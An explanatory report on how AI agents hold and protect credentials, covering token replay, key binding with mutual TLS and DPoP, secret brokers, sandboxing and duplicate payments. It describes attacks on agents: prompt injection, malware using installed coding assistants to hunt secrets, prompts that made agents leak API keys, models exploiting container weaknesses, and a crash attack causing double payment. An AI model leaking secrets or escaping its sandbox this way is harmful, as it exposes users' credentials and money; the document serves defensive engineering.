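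A campaign later in November was much larger. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that attackers stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims and affected systems at more than 400 organisations. They exploited a known flaw in web software to enter servers, then took API keys, database passwords, tokens and other secrets. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the campaign lasted from 9 to 19 November and that the 19,000 victims were individual servers.

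The evidence for these totals is unusually direct because, according to Faisal, CloudSEK gained access to the attackers' infrastructure and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines, with a folder of results for each victim. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, adds that the attackers checked credentials and stockpiled the valuable ones. The log cannot show what later buyers or users did with the credentials.

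It is less clear how much of the speed came from AI. CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered and fully automated, but a fixed program can repeat the same theft on thousands of servers without a model choosing each step. In September, Google described a more clearly agent-based operation, in which a criminal group used several cooperating agents to steal thousands of credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that this took less than six hours. CyberInsider notes that Google had still not seen attackers use agents to discover and exploit new software flaws from start to finish. The agents in this operation coordinated established tools and made tactical decisions with much less human involvement.

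### How deployed agents store their keys

All of these attacks depend on credentials that keep working after they leave their owner's control. GitGuardian's annual report, as quoted by Endor Labs, found 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in the previous year. About 1.28 million were for AI services, a rise of 81%. GitGuardian also found 24,008 distinct credentials in configuration files for MCP, which connects agents to tools.

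The MCP figure comes closest of these to measuring how agents hold credentials. A program usually reads such a configuration file each time it starts, so a key stored there has to stay valid between starts. Most of the 24,008 were therefore probably long-lived keys. But the count covers only published files, so it cannot show what proportion of agents or tool servers rely on long-lived keys instead of short-lived tokens. The OpenID Foundation group observed that most language-model services still required API keys in March 2026, which suggests that the proportion is high.

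Developers also leave keys in the instruction files they write to tell coding agents about a project's rules. Radware's *The New .env* searched public projects on GitHub and found hundreds whose instruction files contained a working password or key. Some gave access to paid AI services, and others to cloud databases containing real data. An agent routinely reads its instruction file, so a key in that file goes to the model provider even if the developer never publishes the project.

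GitGuardian also reports that changes made with Claude Code contained a secret 3.2% of the time, against a baseline of 1.5%. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that coding tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks". The comparison does not establish that the tools caused the difference, because people who use a coding assistant may be less experienced, may publish larger changes at a time, or may build more software that needs keys for AI services. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare similar developers doing similar work with and without the assistant.

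Attackers know where developers and agents keep their keys. Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, analysed the Shai-Hulud malware family, which searches more than 130 file locations and over 80 environment variables for credentials. One version was the first in actual use that could persist through a coding agent's sessions. Google's researchers reported that a criminal group, TeamPCP, plants credential-stealing code in widely used software packages and tampers with the folders where coding assistants work.

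Owners are slow to respond once a secret is public. Sonar cites Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public code project was 94 days. An API key with no expiry date works throughout that period, while Ana's ten-minute token would have expired before most people noticed the leak.

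## What stops a stolen token from working elsewhere?

The booking firm checks the signature, audience, times and permitted actions of Ana's token, but none of these checks depends on who sent the token. A thief's copy therefore works from any machine until 09:10.

Jones and Hardt distinguish two ways to abuse a copied token. In token replay, the attacker sends it to a server where the client has already used it. In token redirect, the attacker sends it to a different server, which accepts it by mistake. Audience restriction prevents token redirect by limiting which server may accept a token. Key binding limits who can send the token. OAuth has two standard methods for key binding, mutual TLS and DPoP.

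*AI Identity* (2026) describes replay as a bigger problem for agents than for people, because agents' tokens typically last longer and are more likely to pass through untrusted tool servers and sub-agents. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, give an example close to Ana's. In A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, a thief could use a bearer token that stays valid for hours to repeat a hotel reservation. They based this assessment on earlier literature and did not test A2A.

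### Naming the server that may accept a token

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) added a "resource" field to token requests. The travel agent uses this field to tell the issuer which server it intends to contact. The issuer should then name that server as the token's audience, so that other servers refuse the token.

The protection is weaker if a token names several servers. Suppose one token covers both the hotel and the airline, and permits reading and changing bookings. Both permissions apply at both companies, and either company could use the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage clients to name one server per token. They also want the address of a server shared by many customers to identify the customer, so that one customer cannot use a token on another's data.

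The plain name "booking-firm" in Ana's token does not prevent one kind of attack. If a false web page sent the travel agent to a counterfeit booking site, the agent might hand over the token, and the site's operator could use it at the real firm, where the name matches. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, covers this attack. The remedy is to replace the name in the token with the actual address to which the client sends its requests. The token would then contain the counterfeit site's address, and the real firm would reject it. The attack works only on clients that learn server addresses while running, as an agent does when its user connects a new tool.

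The client also needs to know that the issuer applied the restriction, but the 2020 standard does not require the issuer to confirm which server a token is for. McGuinness and Hanson (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the issuer's reply include this confirmation. For agents' tools, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the server a token is for and servers to reject tokens issued for other servers. A tool server that calls another service must get a separate token for that service and may not forward the one it received.

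Audience restriction does not stop a thief who sends Ana's token to the booking firm at 09:05, because the token was issued for that firm's server. It would not have stopped the Drift thefts either, since the attacker used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

### Tying a token to a certificate

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server proves its identity, with a certificate that contains its public key. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, use this exchange to bind tokens:

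1. The travel agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the issuer and requests a token.
2. The issuer computes a hash of the agent's certificate, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with another certificate, and puts it in the token.
3. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the booking firm with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The firm hashes the certificate used on that connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it rejects the request.

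A thief who has only the token and connects with another certificate fails this comparison. The thief could also copy the agent's certificate, which is not secret, but couldn't complete the connection without its private key. Only the match matters, so the booking firm doesn't need to trust the certificate's issuer, and an agent can create its own certificate.

The main difficulties with tying tokens to certificates are practical. Many companies place a load balancer in front of their servers, which ends the encrypted connection and passes requests on. The application server doesn't receive the certificate directly, so it must rely on the load balancer to forward the certificate information, usually in an added header. If outsiders can write that header, they can claim to hold any certificate. Campbell and colleagues leave the secure transfer of this information out of scope. Replacing a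 certificate also invalidates every token tied to the old one, so the agent has to request new tokens.

The server must also decide whether to request a certificate before it receives the token, which arrives only after the connection is open. Operators therefore often set up a separate address for clients that use mutual TLS. When a server requests a certificate, web browsers show the user an intrusive menu of certificates, which makes the method awkward for agents that run in a browser.

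### Signing a proof for each request

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) puts the proof in the request instead of the connection. The travel agent creates a key pair and signs a proof when it asks for a token. The issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token. The agent then sends the token with a newly signed proof in every request. If the agent has no credentials of its own with the issuer, the issuer must bind any refresh token to the same key, so a thief cannot get new access tokens with a copied refresh token alone.

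A proof is itself a small JWT. Its header contains the public key, and its signed fields describe the request. For a booking at 09:03, they might be:

| Field | Meaning | Value for Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| htm | the HTTP method, meaning the type of request | POST |
| htu | the address, without any query after a question mark | booking-firm/bookings |
| iat | time of creation | 1796115780 |
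| jti | an identifier unique to this proof | 9f2c61d07be3a85412c7e6b0 |
| ath | a hash of the access token | hash of Ana's token |
| nonce | a recent value from the server, if it supplied one | none |

The booking firm must check that:

1. the request has no more than one proof header
2. the header contains a single, well-formed JWT
3. all the required fields are present
4. the JWT's type marks it as a DPoP proof, so that a JWT signed for another purpose cannot pass as one
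5. the signature algorithm is one that the firm accepts and uses a public and private key
6. the signature is valid for the public key in the proof
7. the proof does not contain a private key
8. the method matches the request
9. the address matches the request, ignoring any query
10. the nonce matches, if the firm supplied one
11. the creation time is recent enough
12. the token hash matches the token in the request, and the proof's public key matches the key named in the token

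The firm can perform these checks in any order, alongside its usual checks on the token. Suppose it accepts proofs for three minutes. The agent makes a genuine booking at 09:03, and a thief who has copied the token, and perhaps the proof, tries to use them:

| What the thief sends | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Token without a proof, at 09:05 | Refused | A key-bound token needs a proof |
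| Token with a proof signed by the thief's own key, at 09:05 | Refused | The key does not match the one named in the token |
| Token and captured proof to the same address, at 09:05 | Passes all twelve checks | Only a record of used identifiers would stop it |
| Token and captured proof to the same address, at 09:07 | Refused | The proof is too old |
| Token and captured proof to the firm's cancellation address, at 09:05 | Refused | The address does not match |
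| Token and captured proof with the address rewritten, at 09:05 | Refused | The signature is no longer valid |
| A colleague's token with the proof captured from Ana's booking, at 09:05 | Refused | The token hash does not match |

The last case matters if the travel agent uses the same key for Ana and her colleague. Without the token hash, a thief could combine a proof made for one person with the other's token.

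Whether a server accepts a key-bound token without a proof depends on the server's software. A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must refuse a key-bound token presented as a bearer token. But Fett and colleagues expect a server that predates DPoP to accept it, because such software typically ignores token fields it doesn't recognise. This lets companies upgrade their servers gradually, but a stolen token still works on a server until it is upgraded. The IETF guidance recommends combining key binding with audience restriction, which at least limits such a token to the server it names.

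Key binding also protects against an attacker who can read the booking firm's logs but not control its server. Audience restriction doesn't help here, because any token in those logs already has the right audience. If the token is key-bound, the attacker still can't use it because they don't have the key.

DPoP is easier to deploy than mutual TLS in some settings, but not stronger in every respect. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods built into TLS can strongly protect against replay and altered messages. A request sent over mutual TLS contains no separate proof for a thief to capture.

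### Remembering used proofs

None of the twelve checks tests whether the firm has seen the proof before. The standard lets a server store each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept that proof, and refuse any repeat, but does not require this. So a server can follow the standard and still accept the 09:05 replay. The firm might refuse a second booking anyway because Ana's token allows only one trip, but a token for reading bookings would usually have no such limit.

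The store can be small. A server that handles 1,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for three minutes has to keep track of 180,000 identifiers at a time. If it stores a 32-byte hash of each, the hashes take up less than 6 megabytes, not counting database overhead. Storing hashes also prevents an attacker from filling the memory with very long identifiers.

Coordination is harder because a busy service usually runs several servers behind one address. If each server keeps its own list and the thief's copy goes to a different server from the genuine request, that server won't detect the reuse. With ten servers, a single proof could work up to ten times. A shared list solves this only if the servers check and record each identifier in one step; otherwise, two copies arriving together might both pass. Every request then has to wait for the shared list, and the operator must decide what happens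 when it is unavailable.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses a different kind of proof, which shows that an agent's plan satisfies a policy, but it has the same limit. A server can check the proof without storing any state, but a gateway still has to keep a running record of used values to stop replay, however strong the cryptography is.

Because each proof can be used only once, the travel agent should sign a new one if the connection drops and it tries again. The firm may already have recorded the first proof, in which case it would reject it.

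A store of used identifiers does not protect against proofs that nobody has used yet. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs future-dated proofs on a work computer, then uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The token hash limits this attack to the life of the current token. A server can limit it further by supplying an unpredictable nonce and refusing proofs without it. The first request then fails and the client has to repeat it with the nonce, but later replies can deliver the next nonce without an extra exchange. A nonce can also carry the server's time, which avoids relying on the client's clock. Since a server may accept the same nonce many times, it still needs the list of identifiers to ensure that each proof is used only once.

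### The unsigned request body

DPoP signs a request's method and address but not its body, which normally lists the hotel, dates and price of a booking. It also leaves out most headers and the query part of the address. If the booking number is in the query, a proof for reading one booking also matches a request to read another.

Fett, Tonge and Heenan (2025), in *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile*, consider what this means for payments. Their profile is a set of stricter OAuth rules, first developed for finance, under which issuers may create only key-bound access tokens. An attacker who captures a proof for a payment might reuse it with a different amount or destination account. In Ana's case, the altered request could book the attacker's own hotel, as long as it stayed within the token's limits. They suggest four mitigations, each of which has limits:

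- *Short-lived nonces* leave the attacker less time to reuse a proof.
- *A store of used identifiers* blocks a second use. If the altered request arrives before the genuine one, however, the server accepts the altered request and refuses the genuine one.
- *Signed requests* also cover the content, so the server can detect a changed price or hotel. An exact copy would still be a matter for replay checks.
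- *Mutual TLS instead of DPoP* removes the separate proof, but brings back the difficulties with certificates and load balancers.

Fett, Tonge and Heenan warn that these measures can add complexity or reduce performance. They regard an attacker who can capture proofs as powerful, and think many systems may not need the extra protection. This reasoning is weaker for agents whose requests pass through a gateway that decrypts them, because anyone who takes over the gateway can see both tokens and proofs.

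DPoP deliberately leaves the message body unsigned, because software between client and server may rearrange a message without changing its meaning, and a signature over the whole message would then fail. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026), a design for organisations that train a model together, adds a hash of the body to a DPoP-style proof. It first converts the body to a standard form, with a fixed order, spacing and number format, so that both sides compute the same hash. Raising a price from 480 to 900 dollars would change the hash and invalidate the request. An ordinary DPoP server would not check the added hash, so both sides have to adopt the extension.

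DPoP also assumes that requests travel over HTTP. A draft submitted to the IETF, *EPOP* (2026), would extend key binding to other connections, including those agents make to tools through MCP.

### Requests signed with the genuine key

An attacker who cannot copy the private key may still get the agent to use it. Fett, Tonge and Heenan describe one such attack, which requires control of an issuer that the agent trusts. Suppose the attacker has stolen Ana's key-bound token and is also an ordinary customer of the travel agent she uses. The attacker's issuer gives the agent Ana's token as if it were a new one for the attacker's account. The agent, now a confused deputy, signs a valid proof, and the booking firm accepts it, so the attacker can access Ana's bookings through the agent. The agent can prevent this by using a different key with each issuer, because the key for the attacker's issuer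 would not match Ana's token. Few systems meet the conditions for the attack, but an agent that lets its users add issuers freely might.

Key binding does not stop prompt injection either, because the agent signs the resulting request as it would any other. That protection has to come from limits on what the token permits. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates the two kinds of protection in a test system that compares four ways to authorise an agent's calls. The DPoP version has the same limits on actions and resources as the one with ordinary scoped tokens, and adds only sender binding and replay detection.

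Where the private key is stored therefore matters as much as the proof of possession. If Drift's tokens had been key-bound, the intruders could not have used copies of the tokens alone. But the intruders were inside Salesloft's systems, and if the private keys were there too, they might have copied the keys or used them in place to sign their own requests.

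## What can an intruder on the agent's own machine still do?

An intruder whose code runs on the agent's machine can often defeat key binding, either by copying the private key or by getting software on the machine to sign with it. The code may arrive in a malicious software package or through a flaw in the agent. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, fixed in version 2.0.65, that allowed a malicious project to send out API keys before the user had agreed to trust the project.

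### What the machine holds

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file, which runs when somebody opens a command line, contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub and credentials for Amazon's model service. On another agent's machine, any program could read the configuration file with all the agent's stored credentials. A typical host holds several kinds of secret:

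| On the machine | Usual place | What a copy gives a thief |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Environment variable, start-up file or configuration file | Access until somebody revokes it |
| Bearer access token | Memory or configuration file | Access until it expires |
| Refresh token | Token store on disk | New access tokens, unless the issuer also demands a key or the client's own credentials |
| Signing key in a file | Configuration folder | New signatures, so key-bound tokens work too |
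| Signing key in hardware | Security chip | Nothing, because the key cannot leave the chip |
| Context, memory files and logs | Agent's working folder | Any secrets the agent has read, and details of its user and tasks |

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that malware had copied the files of OpenClaw, an agent program, from a user's computer. The malware may have been looking only for ordinary passwords and keys, but it also took the agent's behaviour and memory files. According to SC Media, a thief could use a stolen private key to sign messages as the victim's device, and a stolen token to connect to the agent if its network port was open to the outside. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the theft, infers that the memory files probably contain private messages and calendar entries, because instructions told the agent to read and organise boldly.

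OpenClaw agents load their instruction files at every turn and can edit them, as Maiti points out. An intruder who can write to those files could therefore leave instructions that the agent keeps following after the malware is gone.

Malware can also use an agent to search for secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, used AI assistants already installed on developers' machines to do this. The attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. Many secrets on such machines are probably long-lived. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

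### Copying a credential and using it in place

An intruder who copies an API key can keep using it even after the owner has cleaned the machine. Using a credential on the machine without copying it requires continued access, so removing the malware or switching off the machine usually ends the abuse. Until then, the intruder's requests may look like the agent's own.

Fett and colleagues state that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code in the client's environment. The verifier can check which key signed a proof, but not which program requested the signature. Their main example is a hostile script in a web page, and they see no feasible defence at this level except keeping such scripts out.

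A non-exportable key stays inside a security chip or a protected software module, which signs on request but never reveals the key. The intruder therefore cannot copy the key and use it to sign new proofs after losing access to the agent's machine. While that machine is online, however, the intruder can have proofs signed there and send them from that machine or another one. If the booking firm accepts requests only from the agent's usual network address, it blocks requests from the other machine but not from the agent's own.

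An intruder may also be able to bypass the protected key by obtaining tokens tied to a key of their own. In a browser where the user is still logged in, hostile code can start a new authorisation and supply the attacker's key when it collects the token. That token works on the attacker's machine even when the victim's is offline. The attack works only if the issuer grants the new authorisation without asking the user again. An agent that works through a logged-in browser would probably be exposed to the same attack.

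### Proofs signed in advance

The client chooses the creation time in a DPoP proof, so an intruder can sign proofs in advance with later times. Suppose the travel agent's token is valid for eight hours, and the booking firm accepts each proof for three minutes. An intruder who leaves with a copy of the token and 160 proofs, timed three minutes apart, could make 160 requests to one of the firm's addresses over the eight hours. Storing the key in hardware does not prevent this, because the chip signs whatever time it receives.

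The attacker may even be an authorised user, like the bank employee in Fett and colleagues' example. When someone can prepare proofs like this, DPoP shows only that the sender has a proof, not the key.

The remedy is again an unpredictable nonce from the server. Proofs signed on Monday work only until the server retires Monday's nonce, so the server's schedule for changing nonces limits how long this attack can last.

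The standard makes nonces optional. For servers that do not use them, Fett and colleagues recommend short-lived access tokens, which the client renews with a refresh token. An intruder could also prepare proofs for the issuer and later use one with a stolen refresh token to get a new access token. But a proof for the booking firm must contain a hash of the access token, which the intruder cannot compute before the token exists. The intruder would therefore need further access to the key to use the new token.

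### Checking which program is asking

Ganesan proposes an agent equivalent of passkeys, the key pairs that let people log in to websites without a password. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The user signs a statement of what the agent may do and approves high-risk actions one at a time, possibly on a phone. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so injected text cannot make the authenticator use the booking firm's key at a counterfeit site.

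Malicious code on the same machine cannot read the keys, but it can request a signature. The authenticator is meant to reject requests from any program it did not launch. Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request, and that an intruder with administrator rights defeats the check. Malware that gives its tasks to the agent, as in the Nx attack, might also obtain a signature because the request would come from an approved program.

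Through attestation, secure hardware can produce signed evidence of how it stores a key, and some hardware can also show what software is running. Ganesan sorts this evidence into four levels, from keys held in software to cloud hardware that also isolates the agent's code, so that a service can require a minimum level for a sensitive action. With the cloud hardware, the key service releases keys only if the software matches an expected measurement, so an altered system image gets none.

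A matching measurement does not show that the model is still following its user's instructions. *AI Identity* makes the same point about workload identities, which identify a running container but do not show what the agent in it will do next. Ganesan has not yet built the full design, and he bases his judgement that it would have blocked the Nx theft on incident reports.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

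A token vault stores the credential elsewhere and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that is useless to the outside service. *AI Identity* describes two versions. In one, the agent presents the handle and the vault makes the call itself. In the other, the vault returns a short-lived token for that single call. The survey's conclusion that an intruder who steals from the agent gets nothing usable is strictly true only of the first version. In the second, a thief who acts quickly enough can still use the bearer token on the agent's machine.

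*aiAuthZ* (2026) puts a broker on a separate machine. The agent writes a named placeholder where the key would go, and the broker replaces it with the key only after allowing the call. A tool that bypasses the broker finds no long-lived credential on the agent's machine. Maiti instead puts a small broker in its own container beside each agent. This broker adds the key to outgoing requests and limits their rate, size and destination. An intruder in the agent's container can send requests through the broker but cannot see the keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc, so such arrangements are not yet standard practice.

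### The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, tie each use of a secret to a signed authorisation. Their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol has three parties. The *requester* is the agent. The *authorizer* is usually a person with a passkey. The *custodian* is a broker that stores the secrets and makes the calls. The outside service needs no changes because it receives its usual credential. If the booking firm accepted only an API key, Ana's trip would work like this:

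1. Ana registers her passkey with the custodian. The custodian encrypts its secrets with a random key, K, and encrypts K with a second key, W, which Ana's device derives with the passkey. It then erases the readable copies of K and W, so nobody can decrypt the stored data on its own.
2. The travel agent proposes an operation, o, such as one booking at a named hotel for 480 dollars, with an expiry time and a number of uses. The custodian adds a random single-use value, r.
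3. Ana's device displays the operation. If she approves it, her passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function, ‖ joins values together, and the label states the purpose of the signature. Her device also derives W again and sends it to the custodian with the signature, over an encrypted channel.
4. The custodian marks r as used, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
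5. The custodian uses W to recover K, decrypts the API key, makes the booking and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent raises the price to 900 dollars after Ana has approved 480, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches.

Yu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the agent and the network cannot obtain the secret or cause an operation that the authorizer did not approve. The proof makes standard cryptographic assumptions and assumes that the channel from Ana's device to the custodian is private. It also depends on three conditions that cryptography cannot enforce: the custodian must run honest code, Ana's device must display the operation correctly, and the description must include every detail that affects what the call can do. If the description left out the account that receives the deposit, for example, a hijacked agent might be able to fill in the attacker's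 account after Ana had approved.

The evaluation measured speed, not resistance to attack. Over 100 calls on a single machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer credential. The test used software in place of the passkey and left out the time a person needs to read and approve a request, which is likely to matter much more in practice. To reduce that time, Ana can sign a standing grant that allows unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest these grants for repetitive, low-risk work such as reading an inbox.

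### Permitted requests from a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent can still ask a broker for anything the broker allows. Yu and colleagues reply that the agent can only propose operations, which the authorizer must approve, but they acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a dangerous operation if the authorizer approves it. Under a standing grant, nobody reviews individual requests, so the protection depends on how narrowly the authorizer defined the grant. Prompting people more often may not help. Ganesan warns that they may tire of approving prompts, and that only user studies can show whether they read the prompts carefully.

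Another defence is to restrict the requests themselves. The broker in *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) can limit a web request to one server and path, with a fixed format for its contents, and can limit remote commands to approved templates. When prompts asked agents to reveal a web service's API key, the two comparison systems with direct access to the key leaked it in every trial, and the system with the broker never did. The broker added only 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the broker prevents misuse, because even the comparison systems made no successful unauthorised requests.

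### The broker as a target

A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. On 24 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that organisations use as a gateway to language models. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* lists API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords among the secrets the code collected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites an estimate that more than 2,500 organisations may have been exposed.

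An incident responder writing for HackerNoon argues that the attackers chose the LiteLLM gateway because it can reach every model API key in an organisation. They may also have chosen it because an earlier attack on a security scanner had given them the token for publishing it. Whatever their reason, malicious code in such a gateway can reach far more keys than one agent needs.

Jin and colleagues accept that their broker "remains a high-value target". They propose running it in a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to keep a program's memory private even from the operating system. Their prototype does not include this, and their threat model excludes attackers with full control of the machine.

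In Yu and colleagues' design, someone who copies the custodian's disk cannot decrypt the secrets without W. But the custodian decrypts its whole store to make a single call, so an intruder inside the running custodian could copy every secret in it. Standing grants lengthen the exposure, because the custodian needs W for each later call and has to keep it until the grant expires. Yu and colleagues recommend trusted hardware to protect the custodian's memory.

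Such hardware might not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. An operator who installed the malicious version would have run it inside the protected memory along with the genuine code. Attestation would have helped only if the verifier expected a version that somebody had checked. Separate brokers for each agent, as in Maiti's system, would limit the loss from a single break-in if each broker held only the keys its agent needs.

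### Isolating the agent

If the broker runs on the same machine as the agent, the broker's secrets are safe only while the agent's code cannot escape its container. Maiti uses gVisor, software that intercepts a container's requests to the operating system, and allows each agent to connect only to listed addresses. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reading roughly 20% to 40% slower. These slowdowns are small compared with the 0.5 to 3 seconds the model took to respond, but the measurements do not show how well the container withstands an attack.

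There is some evidence that such barriers fail. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which leading models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately introduced into containers, so the result may not apply to properly configured ones. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, entrants demonstrated real flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. The rules required an attack through ordinary use, such as opening a web page or a project, and excluded attacks that only changed the model's text.

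Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control designs on the same benchmark. An operator with a limited budget therefore has little published evidence for choosing between a stronger sandbox and stricter access controls.

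## Can one approval be carried out twice without any token being reused?

Yes, this can happen if the issuer creates a second token for the same approval. Suppose Ana confirms a payment of exactly 500 dollars, and the issuer creates a token that works only once. The payment sub-agent uses the token and the booking firm takes the money, but the firm's reply is lost. The agent cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did, so it asks the issuer for permission to pay. The issuer has recorded only that the first token was used, so it creates another. The firm accepts the new token and takes another 500 dollars.

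In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the term *semantic replay* for carrying out one approval twice without reusing a token. Protections against stolen tokens do not stop it, because the genuine agent sends the request with a new token and a new proof. It can happen when an agent changes its plan, passes the task to another agent, runs two workers at once or restarts after a crash.

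Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *ACRFence* that a dishonest payee could deliberately cause an approved payment to be made twice. Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state to return to after a failure. In their example, the agent pays Bob 500 dollars and then calls a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again because it has no memory of having paid. The bank would have recognised a repeated reference number, but the model writes a new one for the second payment.

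Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without one. The sample is small, but the results fit the explanation. Duplicate checks usually assume that a program will send the same request when it retries, but a language model often words it differently.

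### Counting uses of the approval

Xu and colleagues keep count of how often an agent has used an approval, regardless of how many tokens the issuer has created for it. They define an authorisation instance as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ is the action, e is the confirmation event and b is the budget, meaning the number of times the action may happen. The action includes the person who authorised it, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects. For Ana, σ is a 500-dollar payment to the booking firm for this trip, e is the occasion on which she confirmed it, and b is 1. The agent that carries out the payment and the session it works in are not part of α, so switching to another agent or starting a new session creates no new authority.

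The system must then keep three counts within the budget:

- N_issue(α) ≤ b, where N_issue is the number of uses the issuer makes available
- N_admit(α) ≤ b, where N_admit is the number of uses the system allows to start
- N_effect(α) ≤ b, where N_effect is the number of times the action actually happens

A system can meet one limit and break another. If the issuer allows one use but two workers check at the same moment whether it is still available, both may start a payment. If only one worker starts a payment but sends the request twice, the firm may still charge Ana twice.

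The confirmation event distinguishes an accidental repeat from an intended second payment. If Ana wants to make the same payment again, she confirms it again, which creates a new instance with its own budget. Showing her the same request a second time must not create a new confirmation event. But if the agent wrongly reports a failure and starts a new request, Ana may well approve it, and the system would then allow a second payment. To prevent this, the confirmation screen would need to show that an earlier payment might have gone through.

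### Issue, prepare and commit

Xu and colleagues built a system called CapLease to enforce these limits. A separate check first decides whether the action is allowed at all. CapLease then records each use of the approval in a ledger, which is a database that several agents can share. Ana's payment would go through these steps:

1. **Issue.** The ledger creates one record for this action and confirmation, with one slot marked "issued". If an agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no extra budget. The agent also receives a manifest, a copy of the record's terms that it cannot alter without detection.
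2. **Prepare.** Before paying, the agent presents the manifest. CapLease checks the agent's identity, the payment details and the expiry time, and changes the slot to "prepared" in a single indivisible operation. If two workers try this together, only one can succeed.
3. **Call the payment service.** The agent sends the payment with a key, k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool), which is a hash of the record's identifier ν, the slot's number j and the name of the payment tool.
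4. **Commit.** The firm returns a receipt containing the same key. The ledger checks the key and marks the slot "committed".

A budget of five would give the record five slots, each with its own key.

If the agent crashes after step 2, the ledger still shows the slot as "prepared", whether or not the payment happened. CapLease then sends the same payment again with the same key. If the firm has already taken the money, it returns the earlier result; otherwise it takes the money now, so Ana pays once in either case.

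Ana can revoke her approval until the slot becomes "prepared", after which recovery can still complete the payment. When the travel agent passes the job to the payment sub-agent, it must hand over or reserve part of its budget so that both agents cannot spend that part.

### The receiving service and its keys

The key k is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a room preference to "quiet" is idempotent, but charging a card is not. The draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) describes how a server can use a key to make repeated charges safe. The server processes a request with a new key normally. If the key arrives again, the server returns the stored result if the work is complete, or reports a conflict if it is still running. It also reports an error if the same key arrives with different request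 contents.

An agent that adds an idempotency key cannot assume that the server will honour it, even when connecting through MCP. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency. When Xu and colleagues tested a receiving system that ignored the key, crashes led to duplicate actions. The limits on issued and admitted uses still held, but the ledger could not control what the receiving system did.

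Servers also keep keys for only a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats any request with that key as new. Payabli's *Prevent Duplicate Requests* gives a period of one minute. If the payment sub-agent crashed and recovered five minutes later, it could send the right key to a service with Payabli's rule and still pay twice. An operator therefore needs to know how long the service keeps keys, and should stop automatic recovery before that time runs out. After that, somebody has to check whether the payment went through.

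### How often agents repeat a request

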